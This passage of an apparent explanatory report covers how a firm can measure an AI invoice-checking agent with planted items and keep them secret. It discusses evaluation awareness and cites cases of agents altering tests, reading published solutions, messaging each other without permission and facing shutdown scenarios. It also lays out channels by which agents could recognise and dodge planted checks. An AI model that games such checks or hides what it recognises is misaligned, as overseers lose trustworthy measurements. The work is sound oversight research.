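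### Counting false alarms

To measure false alarms, the firm also plants 200 correct invoices, and the agent flags four. The false-alarm rate is 2%, with a Wilson interval of 0.8% to 5.0%.

Overall accuracy is a poor way to combine the two rates. Ipeirotis (2011) describes a crowdsourcing worker who gave the label G to 99.9% of the websites that were G and 99.2% of those that were X. If 90% of the sites were G, about 90% of the worker's labels would be right, even though the worker almost never recognised an X.

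*Balanced accuracy* avoids this by averaging the catch rate and the share of correct items the agent does not flag. For the invoice agent, it is (94% + 98%) ÷ 2, or 96%. The worker in Ipeirotis's example would score about 50% on those two labels, as would an agent that flagged every invoice or none.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) used balanced accuracy in *An LLM agent for end-to-end computational materials discovery*. Their agent system, DREAMS, searches the scientific literature for porous crystals and screens them for uses such as capturing carbon dioxide. It has to run programs that check whether a file describes a plausible crystal structure, and notice when one of them gives bad results. The researchers tested this with batches of 200 files from their actual work.

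Nine batches contained planted faults that produced no error message. In three of them, 20 rejected files had the scores of accepted ones, so that faulty structures would pass. The other six had a false warning set on six or 12 good files, so that a checking program would reject them. Another 15 batches were unmodified controls. Some of these had unusual statistics for legitimate reasons, such as structures that really lack hydrogen atoms, so an agent couldn't do well by treating every oddity as a fault.

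An agent passed a faulty batch only if it held back every altered file or reran the whole faulty step. It passed a control batch only if it held back nothing and didn't rerun any step in full. The researchers compared DREAMS with three alternatives and ran each one that used a language model five times per batch.

DREAMS had a balanced accuracy of 0.92. A simpler agent with the same model and tools, which decided for itself what to check, scored 0.82. The simpler agent resolved fewer of the faulty batches, and mainly missed those where bad files were hidden among accepted ones. A fixed set of rules triggered reruns on many of the control batches, while a language model without tools missed almost all the faults. A catch rate alone wouldn't have shown the reruns on control batches. DREAMS also did about as well with two other language models.

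The comparison between the two agents reflects care as well as ability. Both used Claude Opus 4.6 and could rerun the same checks, but only DREAMS had to review the results after each step. The simpler agent therefore probably missed some items because it didn't look for them.

The size of the advantage is uncertain because there were only nine different faulty batches. If the two agents did equally well on the control batches, the difference of 0.10 would equal fewer than two of those nine. The test also left out faults that don't affect the overall statistics. Every faulty batch had at least one count outside its normal range, and Chen and colleagues told the agents what those ranges were.

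The invoice firm cannot predict from balanced accuracy or the planted items alone what share of the agent's flags will be right in practice. Of the agent's 192 flags on the 400 planted invoices, 188 (98%) were right. But if only one in 1,000 ordinary invoices is wrong, a 2% false-alarm rate produces about 20 false alarms a month and at most one correct flag, so fewer than 5% of the flags on ordinary invoices would be right. The firm can measure this share directly, since someone has to investigate those flags anyway.

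### Estimating how many flaws remain

The firm may also want to know how many real errors the agent left behind. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* (1977), a report for the US Air Force, analyses Mills's method of estimating this from seeded errors. If testers find seeded and natural flaws equally easily, then

natural flaws in total ≈ natural flaws found × seeded flaws planted ÷ seeded flaws found.

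For example, an agent reviews a large archive of old invoices in which the firm has planted 50 flaws. It finds 40 of them, along with 24 natural flaws that the firm confirms are real. The estimated total of natural flaws is 24 × 50 ÷ 40, or 30, so about six remain unfound. The firm has to confirm the 24 first because false alarms among them would raise the estimate.

Simon Fraser University's *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy* states the condition that the seeded faults have to be representative of actual ones. Suppose the agent catches 80% of the seeded flaws but only half of the natural ones. The 24 natural flaws it found are then half of 48, so 24 remain instead of six. The firm couldn't tell this from the results, because it would see the same counts, 40 and 24, in both cases. An audit of ordinary invoices could reveal the difference.

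This failure is especially likely in work that people have already checked. Those checks will have removed most of the easy errors, and the remaining ones tend to be hard to find, so the firm would have to plant errors that are just as hard to find.

Some kinds of flaw are harder to find than others, and the firm can correct for this by making a separate estimate for each kind. Suppose the 50 seeded flaws were 25 wrong amounts, of which the agent found 24, and 25 duplicates, of which it found 16. Its 24 natural finds were four wrong amounts and 20 duplicates. The separate estimates are 4.2 wrong amounts and 31.3 duplicates, or about 35 natural flaws in total. That leaves about 11 still to be found, instead of the six estimated from all the seeded flaws together. *A comprehensive evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating software defect content* (2000) likewise recommends models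 that allow some defects to be harder to detect than others. Separate estimates don't help if natural duplicates are harder to find than planted ones.

The estimate also varies by chance. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* gives an example equivalent to a program with 80 errors of its own and 20 seeded ones. A tester finds 25 errors in total. If five of them are seeded, the formula gives the right answer, 80. If six are seeded, it gives 63, and if four are, it gives 105. In the archive example, the Wilson interval for the catch rate runs from 67% to 89%, which puts the number of natural flaws between 27 and 36. The full range is somewhat wider, because the number of natural flaws the agent finds also varies by chance. Duran and Wiorkowski show how to calculate proper confidence limits for this method.

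The Air Force report also describes a variant proposed by M. Hyman that requires no planting. Two people test the same program independently, and the errors the first person finds are treated as the seeded ones. If one finds 20 errors, the other finds 25, and five are on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 25 ÷ 5, or 100. The firm could do this with two agents, but if both use the same model, they will probably find the same easy errors and overlook the same hard ones. Their lists will then overlap too much, and the estimate will be too low.

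If the agent finds no natural flaws, the seeding formula gives an estimate of zero, however careless the agent is. The firm can instead calculate how likely the agent would be to miss a given number of flaws. An agent that catches 94% of natural flaws has a 6% chance of missing the only flaw in a stack. An agent that catches half has a 50% chance of missing a single flaw and, if its misses are independent, a 25% chance of missing both flaws when there are two.

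## Testing whether planted items can be recognised

In 2024, Anthropic gave its model Claude 3 Opus a retrieval test, which hides a sentence in a long text and asks a question that only this sentence answers. Nobody asked the model whether anything in the text was planted, but it correctly speculated that someone had inserted the sentence "as a joke or to test if I was paying attention", as Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) recount in *EvalDetectBench*.

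Claude 3 Opus could become suspicious of the sentence only after finding it, so its suspicion didn't help it pass. An agent that can recognise a planted invoice before checking the figures is a bigger problem.

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability or tendency to recognise that it is being tested. The term covers three things. A model may be able to tell a test from real work when asked. It may mention unprompted that it could be in a test. It may also behave differently because it thinks it could be in a test. Establishing this last effect takes a separate experiment.

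A newer model can be better than its predecessor at recognising tests but mention its suspicions less often. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found this when it tested Claude Opus 4.6. O'Brien reports in *Evaluation Awareness* that the model correctly identified tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. But it mentioned suspecting a test in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Someone counting only these mentions would have concluded that awareness had fallen by about four-fifths.

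### Reading the agent's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, so the simplest measure is to search this text for signs that they suspect a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested four models as research assistants at an AI company, with opportunities to sabotage safety research. A language model scanned the transcripts for any mention of a test, and people reviewed the ones it flagged. A pre-release version of Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility in 12.7% of cases without written reasoning and 17.1% with it. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were 26.5% and 36.3%. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but the researchers couldn't see that model's reasoning.

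These rates depend on what counts as a mention. Souly and colleagues included hypothetical remarks, though the models often went on to do the task and later reasoned as if it were real. Kissane and colleagues counted only cases where the model recognised that the scenario was artificial. For example, a test's instructions might say that nobody will deploy a model that scores above 50%. If the model then considers scoring lower on purpose, that doesn't count by itself, because the model may simply believe the instructions.

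The invoice firm can search its agent's logs in the same way, for remarks such as "this supplier looks made up". It should count them separately for planted and ordinary invoices, because models are also suspicious of real work. When Kissane and colleagues gave two Claude models harmful requests that real users had sent, the models said they suspected a test about 1% of the time. If the agent makes such remarks about 3% of both planted and ordinary invoices, it is suspicious in general, and the planted invoices don't seem more suspicious to it than the real ones. If it makes them about 3% of the planted invoices but only 0.3% of the ordinary ones, it can probably tell that some of the invoices are planted.

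A log with no such remarks is weak evidence that the agent noticed nothing. Li and colleagues cite work in which models that don't reason in writing mentioned tests less than 1% of the time, though their behaviour didn't clearly suggest they were unaware. Written reasoning may also leave out things that influenced the model.

Anthropic therefore also looks for awareness of tests in its models' internal activity. An investigator with tools for reading this activity reviews transcripts of automated audits, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, scored at least 6 in 43% of transcripts. The figures for earlier models were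 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

Stated suspicion has risen too. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which share an underlying model, voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. cheema complains that the wording of the 43% figure leaves unclear how common awareness is, and that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changes the model's behaviour. The audits also contain stranger situations than a stack of invoices, so none of these percentages applies directly to planted items.

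OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers a broader category called *verbalized metagaming*, in which a model reasons in writing about how someone will grade or reward it. An agent that writes about which errors the firm is likely to count is metagaming, even if it doesn't suspect that any particular invoice was planted. The firm should search for this kind of remark too. OpenAI warns elsewhere that metagaming may stop being legible in a model's written reasoning during training.

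### Asking a model to identify tests

Most firms can't inspect a commercial model's internal activity, but they can ask it questions. Li and colleagues built a benchmark, EvalDetectBench, to measure how well models tell tests from real use when asked. It contains 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, including ordinary chats and long programming sessions. A judge model reads each transcript and answers up to five questions about it, such as whether its main purpose was to do something useful or to evaluate a model. The transcript's score is the share of answers that point to a test.

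The researchers summarise each judge's scores with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript has a higher score than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. A judge that guesses gets about 0.5, and a judge that always gives test transcripts higher scores than real ones gets 1.

The twelve judges' scores ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. Each company's newest model scored highest among that company's models, so an overseer should repeat any recognisability test whenever the agent's model changes.

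The results depend heavily on what the model is asked. GPT-5.4 almost never identified transcripts from two benchmarks of practical work as tests when asked about the motivation behind the interaction, but it identified more than 89% of the same transcripts when asked where the interaction came from. An overseer who asked only about motivation would have concluded that the tests were nearly impossible to recognise.

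Li and colleagues dealt with this by choosing questions separately for each judge. They wrote a list of 20, tried every combination of up to five on a fifth of the transcripts, and kept the one with the highest AUROC. A fixed set of questions from earlier research gave AUROCs up to 0.08 lower. The best of more than 21,000 combinations is likely to do well partly by luck, so they checked the method on transcripts they hadn't used for the choice.

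The scores also depend on which model wrote the transcript. Li and colleagues took real transcripts from six models and had each model judge all of them. Every judge rated the transcripts from Claude Opus 4.5 as most like real use. The writer accounted for 11.25% of the variation in scores, although it should have made no difference because all the transcripts were real. If a study's tests come from one model and its real transcripts from another, a judge can appear to recognise tests when it is partly recognising the writer. Having the judge's model rewrite up to nine of the last messages didn't solve this. The researchers recommend using real transcripts from the judge's own family of models.

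The same problem could arise with the invoices if the firm shows the judge a record of an agent's work on each one. To avoid this, the same agent should process both the planted and the ordinary invoices. But if a language model wrote the planted invoices and suppliers wrote the ordinary ones, the judge may recognise the model's style. The working agent could recognise it too, so the firm should leave this difference in the test and treat it as a fault in the planted items.

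### Comparing tests with real transcripts

A judge that sees one transcript at a time must estimate how common tests are, and models are often badly wrong about this. Kissane and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to rate transcripts from 0 (certainly a test) to 10 (certainly real), and it sometimes confidently rated real programming sessions as tests. The researchers preferred to show the judge a test transcript beside a real one and ask which was more realistic. They repeated this with many real transcripts. The test transcript's *realism win rate* is the share of pairs in which the judge chose it, and would be about 50% if the judge couldn't tell tests from real transcripts.

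They applied this to Petri, an automated auditor. In a Petri audit, one language model plays the user and invents the replies from the software, while the model under test tries to do its job. In this study, the job was to fix a bug so that the program passed its tests, but one test was impossible to pass, and the user had told the model not to change the tests. The model could either report the problem or cheat by altering the test.

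By default, the auditor made up everything, including the instructions, the tools and the code. The researchers then gave it a library of real instructions, tool descriptions and codebases to copy or adapt. They ran 50 audits under each condition, ten for each of five bugs, and compared them with one researcher's own sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. As mentioned earlier, the real material raised the average win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%. Real instructions and tool descriptions without the codebases also helped substantially.

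To find out what gave the tests away, the researchers analysed the judge's reasons in the cases where it chose correctly. With real material, the judge cited a "too clean" transcript much less often. It also cited artificial pressure and unrealistic user behaviour less often. It cited inconsistent tool replies slightly more often, probably because the auditor had to keep track of a more complicated environment.

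The win rate stayed near 0% even with the real material in a more dramatic scenario, where a model learns that its operators are about to shut it down and has a chance to prevent it. Rewriting the scenario to make it more detailed and plausible raised the rate to 15.0%, and adding the real material to the rewritten version raised it only to 19.3%. In comparisons between real transcripts, Sonnet 4.5 also consistently found those with harmful requests less realistic than ordinary programming sessions.

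More realistic audits didn't significantly change how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated on the impossible test. The older Sonnet 3.7 cheated slightly more often in the realistic versions, but the margin of error was large. Kissane and colleagues call this result preliminary, since a model might change its behaviour only when it is at least 99% sure whether it is being tested. Even at 32.8%, the judge identified the test in about two-thirds of the pairs.

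Souly and colleagues distinguish suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the environment, meaning the simulated user and software. To measure the effect of the environment alone, they took real programming sessions from their own institute and had a language model summarise the task in each. They then ran those tasks through their simulation, so that the real and simulated sessions involved the same kinds of work. The best judge, the pre-release Opus 4.5, picked out the simulated session only 62% of the time, and most of the others did worse than chance. All the judges still rated the sabotage scenarios as more test-like than real use, often because the stakes were higher.

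A win rate is easy to compare with AUROC because both concern a random pair of one test and one real transcript. A win rate of 32.8% means the judge identified the test in 67.2% of pairs, which corresponds roughly to an AUROC of 0.67. The table puts the results on the AUROC scale. The studies used different judges and different real transcripts, so small differences between their results mean little.

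| Tests that the judge compared with real use | How often it identified the test in a pair |
|---|---|
| Coding audits with invented material | 95.4% |
| The same audits with real instructions, tools and code | 67.2% |
| Shutdown scenario, with real material | Nearly 100% |
| Shutdown scenario, rewritten | 85.0% |
| Shutdown scenario, rewritten, with real material | 80.7% |
| AISI's simulation of ordinary tasks | 62% for the best judge |
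| EvalDetectBench, from AUROC | 76% to 89% |

Planted items have an advantage over all of these tests because the rest of the work stream is real. The firm needs to imitate only an invoice, while Petri has to imitate the user, the software and the code. But a task can look like a test even in a real environment, as a genuine invoice for €900,000 from an unknown supplier might. According to Souly and colleagues, such suspicion is less worrying if the same tasks occur in real work, since they would make the model equally suspicious there. The firm could therefore plant such an invoice if it sometimes receives real ones like it, but it should make sure that the planted ones don't arouse more suspicion than the real ones.

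### A sorting test for planted items

The firm can use the same approach on single invoices before it plants them:

1. Take 100 planted invoices and 100 ordinary ones from the same months, and shuffle them.
2. Give each invoice to a fresh session of the agent's own model, with the files and tools that the agent will have in the real job.
3. Explain that the firm planted some of the invoices, and ask five questions about whether this is one of them. Choose the questions beforehand, using other invoices.
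4. Score each invoice by the share of answers that say it was planted, and calculate AUROC.
5. Read the reasons for the highest scores, and look up which of those invoices were really planted.

The agent's own model is the right judge because the firm wants to know what this agent can recognise. Kissane and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek v3.2, which come from different companies, varied dramatically in how well they identified the same tests. The judge also needs the agent's tools. If it sees only a picture of each invoice, it can't discover that someone created all 100 planted files on the same afternoon.

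If all the planted invoices contain a wrong amount and almost none of the ordinary ones do, the model can sort them nearly perfectly by comparing each invoice with its purchase order. The test would then measure how well the model finds errors, which the firm wants its agent to do. To avoid this, the firm should include the same number of errors in both groups. For example, 50 of the planted invoices could be correct, like those it already plants to count false alarms, and 50 of the ordinary ones could contain natural errors from its records. If it has too few recorded errors, it can withhold the purchase orders, so that the model can't tell which amounts are wrong and has to rely on the invoices' appearance and history.

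In the real stream, an agent that finds a wrong amount may well guess that the firm planted it, since real errors are so rare. But by then it has already done the check, so the sorting test should focus on what the agent could notice before checking.

#### What score is too high?

Some variation in AUROC is due to chance. If the model can't tell the two groups apart, the standard error of AUROC is about

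√((*a* + *b* + 1) ÷ (12 × *a* × *b*)),

where *a* and *b* are the numbers of planted and ordinary invoices. With 100 of each, this is 0.041, so a model that only guesses will usually score between 0.42 and 0.58.

The firm also needs to know how much recognition could distort its miss rate at a given AUROC. Suppose the model recognises a share *r* of the planted invoices with certainty and can't distinguish the others from ordinary ones. In a random pair, it gives the planted invoice the higher score every time it recognises that invoice, and half of the time otherwise. AUROC is therefore *r* + (1 − *r*)/2, so *r* is 2 × AUROC − 1.

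The next table shows what would happen if the agent caught every error in the invoices it recognised as planted and missed half of the errors in all the others. The last row matches the example from the beginning, in which the agent recognised 16 of the firm's 20 planted invoices.

| AUROC | Planted invoices recognised | Measured miss rate | Miss rate on real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0% | 50% | 50% |
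| 0.60 | 20% | 40% | 50% |
| 0.70 | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| 0.80 | 60% | 20% | 50% |
| 0.90 | 80% | 10% | 50% |

A reasonable rule is to stop using a set of planted items if its AUROC is above 0.60. At that level, an agent that exploits what it recognises could lower its measured miss rate by a fifth. With 100 invoices in each group, a set that the model can't recognise at all has less than a 1% chance of exceeding 0.60 by luck, and a set whose true AUROC is 0.70 will almost always exceed it. But a set whose true value is exactly 0.60 will pass about half the time. A firm that can't accept that much error should test more invoices or set a lower limit.

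This is a strict standard. Kissane and colleagues' improved coding audits would fail it, and AISI's simulation of ordinary tasks would narrowly fail it when the best judge is used. The standard should be easier to meet with invoices, since the firm can start from real ones and change a single figure.

AUROC can also be close to 0.5 when a few of the planted invoices are obvious forgeries. If the model recognises five of the 100 planted invoices with certainty and can't tell the rest from ordinary ones, AUROC is only 0.525. The firm should therefore look at the invoices that the model labels as planted every time. If these include eight planted and seven ordinary invoices, the model is probably just labelling a certain kind of invoice as planted. If they include eight planted invoices and no ordinary ones, the firm should discard those eight and find out what they have in common.

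After correcting the problem, the firm needs a new set of planted invoices for the next sorting test. If it keeps revising the same 100 until they pass, those invoices may just happen to fool the model on these questions, while the next 100 still have the same faults.

#### Testing the whole stack

A model that sees one invoice at a time can't detect patterns across invoices. The working agent may have all of them, and it could find that twenty suppliers have no previous invoices or that their addresses all follow the same format.

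To test for this, the firm can give the model a complete stack of 1,000 ordinary and twenty planted invoices and ask for the twenty most likely to be planted. Random picking would get about 0.4 right on average, and three or more right less than 1% of the time. If the model gets five right, the planted invoices have something in common that it can detect.

Kissane and colleagues tried a similar method, in which the judge had to find one test among many real transcripts. They abandoned it because long transcripts made it expensive and because the judge could pick out the test for reasons unrelated to realism. In one experiment, for example, the judge pointed out that a test was much longer than the real chats around it, even though real chats can be long too. The second problem matters less for the invoice firm because its comparison stack is the agent's actual work. If the planted invoices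 are longer than everything else in the stack, the agent can use that to spot them too. The firm only has to ensure that the ordinary invoices are a normal month's worth rather than a selection made for convenience.

### Does asking overstate what the agent notices?

An agent in the middle of a job has no particular reason to wonder whether an invoice is planted, and only about 2% of the invoices it sees are. The sorting test prompts the model to consider the possibility and uses a set in which half of the invoices are planted. To be 99% sure that a particular invoice in the real stream was planted, an agent would need to see a feature about 5,000 times as common on planted invoices as on ordinary ones. The firm could therefore discard good planted items because a model recognised them under conditions that never occur at work.

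Li and colleagues accept that asking may reveal more than a model would notice by itself. They treat the result as an upper bound because a model that can't tell tests from real use when asked is unlikely to do so spontaneously. An upper bound is useful for deciding whether to plant an item because a firm that wrongly accepts a set may trust a careless agent for months, whereas wrongly rejecting one only wastes the time spent making the invoices.

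Using AUROC also removes part of the problem. If the question makes the model equally more suspicious of every invoice, their order doesn't change, so AUROC doesn't either. But the question could raise suspicion of some invoices more than others, such as unusual but genuine ones. Li and colleagues point out that this would still distort the result, and that a method based on asking can't measure by how much.

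The bound can also be too low. Poor questions may fail to reveal what the model can recognise, as GPT-5.4's answers showed. The working agent may have information that the judge lacks, such as which invoices turned out to be planted last month. The model could also falsely say that it can't recognise the items, so that the firm keeps using recognisable ones. Li and colleagues say that neither their study nor earlier ones tested for this.

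The firm can detect the simplest forms of dishonesty or lack of effort by adding ten crude forgeries to the sorting test, such as an invoice from "Example Supplier Ltd" dated 31 February, and leaving them out of the score. A model that doesn't identify these as fake isn't trying, or is hiding what it knows. Identifying them doesn't prove that it answered honestly about the rest, because a model that wanted to mislead the firm would have good reason to label the obvious ones correctly.

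## Keeping planted items secret from agents with memory, logs and parallel copies

Even if the invoice firm's planted invoices look exactly like real ones, agents may recognise them because they turn up too often. Suppose the firm splits a large stack among twenty copies of its agent and adds a random ten of its 50 planted invoices to each copy's share. With 200 placements, the copies see each planted invoice four times on average, but each ordinary invoice only once. About 93% of the planted invoices will appear at least twice. If the copies can compare what they have seen, they can tell that any invoice two of them have seen is planted.

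The copies can also do this while they work. Suppose they work one after another, and each adds the invoices it has seen to a shared list. The second copy will find about 20% of its planted invoices on the list, the sixth will find 67%, and the eleventh will find 89%. The average over all twenty copies is 75%. If the copies properly check the planted invoices they find on the list but miss half of the errors in everything else, the firm will measure a miss rate of about 12%.

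A single agent with a persistent memory can learn the same thing if the firm plants the same invoices in October and November. A repeated invoice also looks like a duplicate bill. If the agent flags it for that reason, the firm can't tell whether the agent noticed the wrong amount.

### Evidence from paid crowdsourcing

Crowdsourcing companies had trouble keeping planted items secret from human workers long before the problem arose with AI agents. At CrowdFlower, Oleson and colleagues saw accuracy fall from 97% to 85% over four jobs as workers learned the planted "gold" questions. A worker who knows these questions can pass the checks and answer everything else carelessly.

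Checco and colleagues studied how quickly workers could identify gold questions by pooling counts of the questions they had seen. A company usually has far fewer gold questions than ordinary ones, so it shows each gold question more often. Workers can therefore use the counts to tell which questions are gold, even when those questions look exactly like the rest.

The researchers first modelled a job with 2,000 ordinary questions and 100 gold ones. They calculated that once 50 workers had joined, the group had a better than 99.9% chance of recognising a gold question, even if each worker did only ten questions. A larger gold set slowed recognition. When gold questions made up more than 16% of the job and workers answered 30 questions each on average, the chance was still below 20% after a quarter of the work.

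They then replayed the logs of two real jobs in which people had classified sentences from political texts. They assumed that all workers pooled their counts, spent time only on questions that were probably gold, and guessed on any gold question the counts had missed. In the first job, the researchers varied the share of gold questions and the number of people who answered each ordinary question. When either was low, workers eventually needed only a fifth of the original time, because they could ignore about eight of the ten questions on a page. In the second job, where 4.3% of the questions were gold, workers saved about half their time, and their accuracy fell by about 4%.

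In both jobs, workers' average accuracy on gold questions stayed above the 70% they needed to avoid rejection, so the company would have accepted people who ignored much of the real work. The attack needs wide participation. If only 10% of the workers pooled their counts, they would save almost no time. This gives some protection when the workers are people, but copies of an agent that all read the same notes file would take part automatically.

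Real workers behaved much better than the simulated ones. Checco and colleagues asked 244 people to decide whether reviews of shoes and clothes mentioned a problem with size or fit. One group saw a marker on every gold question, and a control group saw none. People with markers spent longer on the gold questions but didn't neglect the others. After the first three pages, which gave them time to learn that the markers were accurate, they answered 92% of the ordinary questions correctly, compared with 64% in the control group. The researchers suggest that people may work better when they aren't worrying about hidden checks, but say the result needs confirming.

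A third group saw unreliable markers, which missed a third of the gold questions and gave low confidence for another third. This group worked no differently from the control group. The simulation shows only what workers could do if they recognized gold questions. All the workers with markers knew the markers came from the company running the task, so they may have been more conscientious than people who had secretly pooled what they knew.

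#### What Checco and colleagues tried against it

The researchers tested some countermeasures and only discussed others. Raising the share of gold questions from 4.4% to 12.4% made them harder to recognise, but would have added about 54% to the cost of the job. Always choosing the gold question that workers had seen least made no significant difference. With such a small set, questions repeat often even when they are all used equally.

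A company could also look for workers who spend much less time on ordinary questions than on gold ones. This could penalise honest people who work quickly, or who slow down when they suspect a check, and dishonest workers could evade it by spreading their time evenly. Keeping the same workers for longer exposes fewer gold questions, because each newcomer starts with a test made of them. This doesn't help with an agent that has persistent memory, because it learns more about the company's checks the longer it stays.

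Checco and colleagues thought the ideal solution would be to generate a new gold question every time, as long as the questions differed enough from one another. Changing one number in a template isn't enough, because workers can also pool near matches. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025), a paper on people who label data for language models, still lists collusion as a weakness of gold questions.

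### How agents can learn which items are checks

Unlike crowdworkers, who have to decide to share what they know, copies of an agent can share it without meaning to beat the checks. For example, one copy might save the note "Harlow Paper overcharges, check its amounts", which would be useful advice if Harlow Paper were a real supplier. The table lists seven ways such information can reach an agent.

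| Channel | How to close it | How to test that it is closed |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent memory | Restore the memory saved before the batch, or never reuse an item | Have one session save a made-up phrase, and ask a later session for it |
| Shared notes and messages | Give each copy its own folder, and block connections between copies | Ask one copy to get a made-up phrase to another by any route it can find |
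| Logs of earlier work | Keep logs and scores under an account that the agent can't use | Search for planted invoice numbers with the agent's own permissions |
| Version history | Remove the history from every file in the stack | Try to recover the original figure from the agent's copy |
| Timestamps and other file metadata | Send planted and ordinary items through the same intake process | Have a program try to sort them by metadata alone |
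| Feedback from grading | Delay it, and give only totals | Give a fresh agent all past feedback, and ask it to pick out the planted items |
| Published examples in training data | Publish only retired items | Ask each new model to complete an item from its first half |

#### Memory, notes and logs

The made-up phrase is a *canary*, a string that appears nowhere else. If it turns up in another session, the firm knows that information can travel there. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) used canaries and other methods to trace private data through groups of cooperating agents. It counted a leak whenever an agent passed on data that the recipient didn't need for its task. Data leaked in messages between agents in 68.8% of runs, in shared memory in 46.7%, and in final outputs in 27.2%. In about 42% of runs, data leaked only through messages or shared memory. The study tested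 older models, such as GPT-4o, and didn't involve planted items, but it shows why the firm should search for its canaries in messages and memory as well as in finished work.

Researchers who test agents' memory also have to prevent leaks between sessions. *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026) creates a fresh, isolated memory store for each series of sessions. Xiao (2026), in *ClawProBench*, requires a fresh copy of the files for every trial and keeps caches, memory, sessions and earlier outputs separate. Turning off the memory tool may not be enough, because an agent can keep notes in ordinary files. In some of its tests, *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (2026) therefore turns off an agent's built-in memory tools and tells the agent not to use its working files as a substitute. The agent could ignore that instruction, so an overseer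 should also compare the files before and after each session.

Wiping the memory can mean that the firm tests a different agent from the one it uses, such as one that no longer remembers that a supplier changed its bank account in May. Restoring the memory from before the batch also deletes whatever the agent learned from the real invoices. The firm may do better to leave the memory alone and never plant the same invoice twice. The agent then won't see any planted invoice it remembers again, although it may still learn what the planted invoices have in common.

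Earlier sessions can also leave the answer in the company's records. In *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), a simulated user told an agent a fact in one session and asked it not to act on it yet. A later session tested whether the agent remembered the fact. In early trials, some agents had already processed a refund in the first session, so the later test counted as a success before the agent had done anything in it. The researchers changed the scoring to count a success only if the required change happened during the later session. They also used a program to confirm that the fact was absent from that session's inputs and the starting database. The invoice firm should check that nobody has already rejected a planted invoice and that the agent's notes don't mention it.

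Separate folders don't isolate copies that can reach the same database or website. In an OpenAI evaluation in July 2026, agents messaged one another without permission. The firm should therefore have its copies try to break their isolation in a rehearsal before relying on it in a test.

#### Version history and metadata

In November 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, described several leaks it had found by searching the logs of its own agent evaluations. One was in SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix past bugs in open-source software. Other users of the benchmark had reported that agents could see later changes to the code in the project's history. CAISI found runs in which Claude Opus 4 had looked at such changes, but no runs in which it had looked at the official fix for its own task. In two of 498 tasks, OpenAI's o3 found a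 newer version of the software online and read the solution there.

CAISI also runs Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles in which the agent has to find a secret string. It identified three cases in which GPT-5 used a published solution to solve a puzzle, and one in which o3 did. Agents also found a secret string that someone had accidentally left in a configuration file. Successful cheating was relatively rare on most of CAISI's benchmarks, but attempts were much more common. These were mostly 2025 models, and newer ones are probably better at finding published solutions and leftover strings.

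The version history of the delivery company's workbook might show that an employee changed Belfast's figures from kilometres to miles last Tuesday. The agent could then find the error without checking any units. If the company removes the history from only that workbook, the workbook will stand out, so the company should remove it from all of them. If the agent needs the history for its job, the company can build one in which the wrong figures were there from the start.

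Metadata can also reveal which items are planted. The invoice firm can email its planted invoices to the accounts department on different days, so that its own systems date and number them like any others. The firm can then test whether a simple program, given only the creation times, author names, file sizes and invoice numbers, can tell new planted invoices from ordinary ones better than chance.

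Removing planted invoices can create another clue. If the firm deletes twenty invoices from October's records, an agent reading those records in November may notice that twenty invoice numbers are missing. It may also remember handling an invoice that no longer exists. The firm can reduce this risk by hiding all rejected invoices, both real and planted, from later sessions.

#### Feedback and publication

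Feedback can identify planted items. On the crowdsourcing platform that Checco and colleagues used, workers who missed a gold question immediately saw which question it was and the correct answer. A score alone can also identify a planted item. If an agent can resubmit a batch with one flag removed and see its score fall from 20 to 19, the agent can infer that the firm was counting that invoice. The firm should not give the agent access to scores for individual batches.

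An agent with internet access may also look for published answers. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) found agents that searched for a benchmark on Hugging Face, which hosts datasets and models, instead of solving the task. In response to its own findings, CAISI decided to run its coding evaluations entirely offline. For cybersecurity evaluations, it lets agents install software packages and visit approved sites. An invoice agent that needs exchange rates could likewise have access only to a site that publishes them.

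Blocking internet access during a test doesn't help if the model saw the items in training. A firm should retire items before publishing them as examples, and check whether its model provider keeps customers' data for training. CAISI suggests developers could share solutions only on request. Publishing the method also carries some risk. *EMemBench* (2026) generates new questions from each agent's own actions, but acknowledges that a model could still learn the fixed templates behind them.

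The test for training data is much weaker than the others. If a model is given the first half of an old planted invoice and produces the exact bank reference from the second half, the invoice was almost certainly in its training data. But a model that fails this test may still recognise the full invoice.

#### Searching the logs for leaks

Some leaks will get past all these tests, so the firm should also search the agent's logs for attempts to find the checks. CAISI used language models for this and had people review the results. It started with broad rules, such as flagging every internet search, because it was easier to discard false alarms later than to find missed behaviour. Telling the reviewing model the intended solution made it more reliable, as did combining the results of several reviewers.

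At the invoice firm, a reviewer that knows the intended solution must know which invoices are planted. Its report will probably identify them, so the firm has to keep the report as secret as the register.

### A rotation policy

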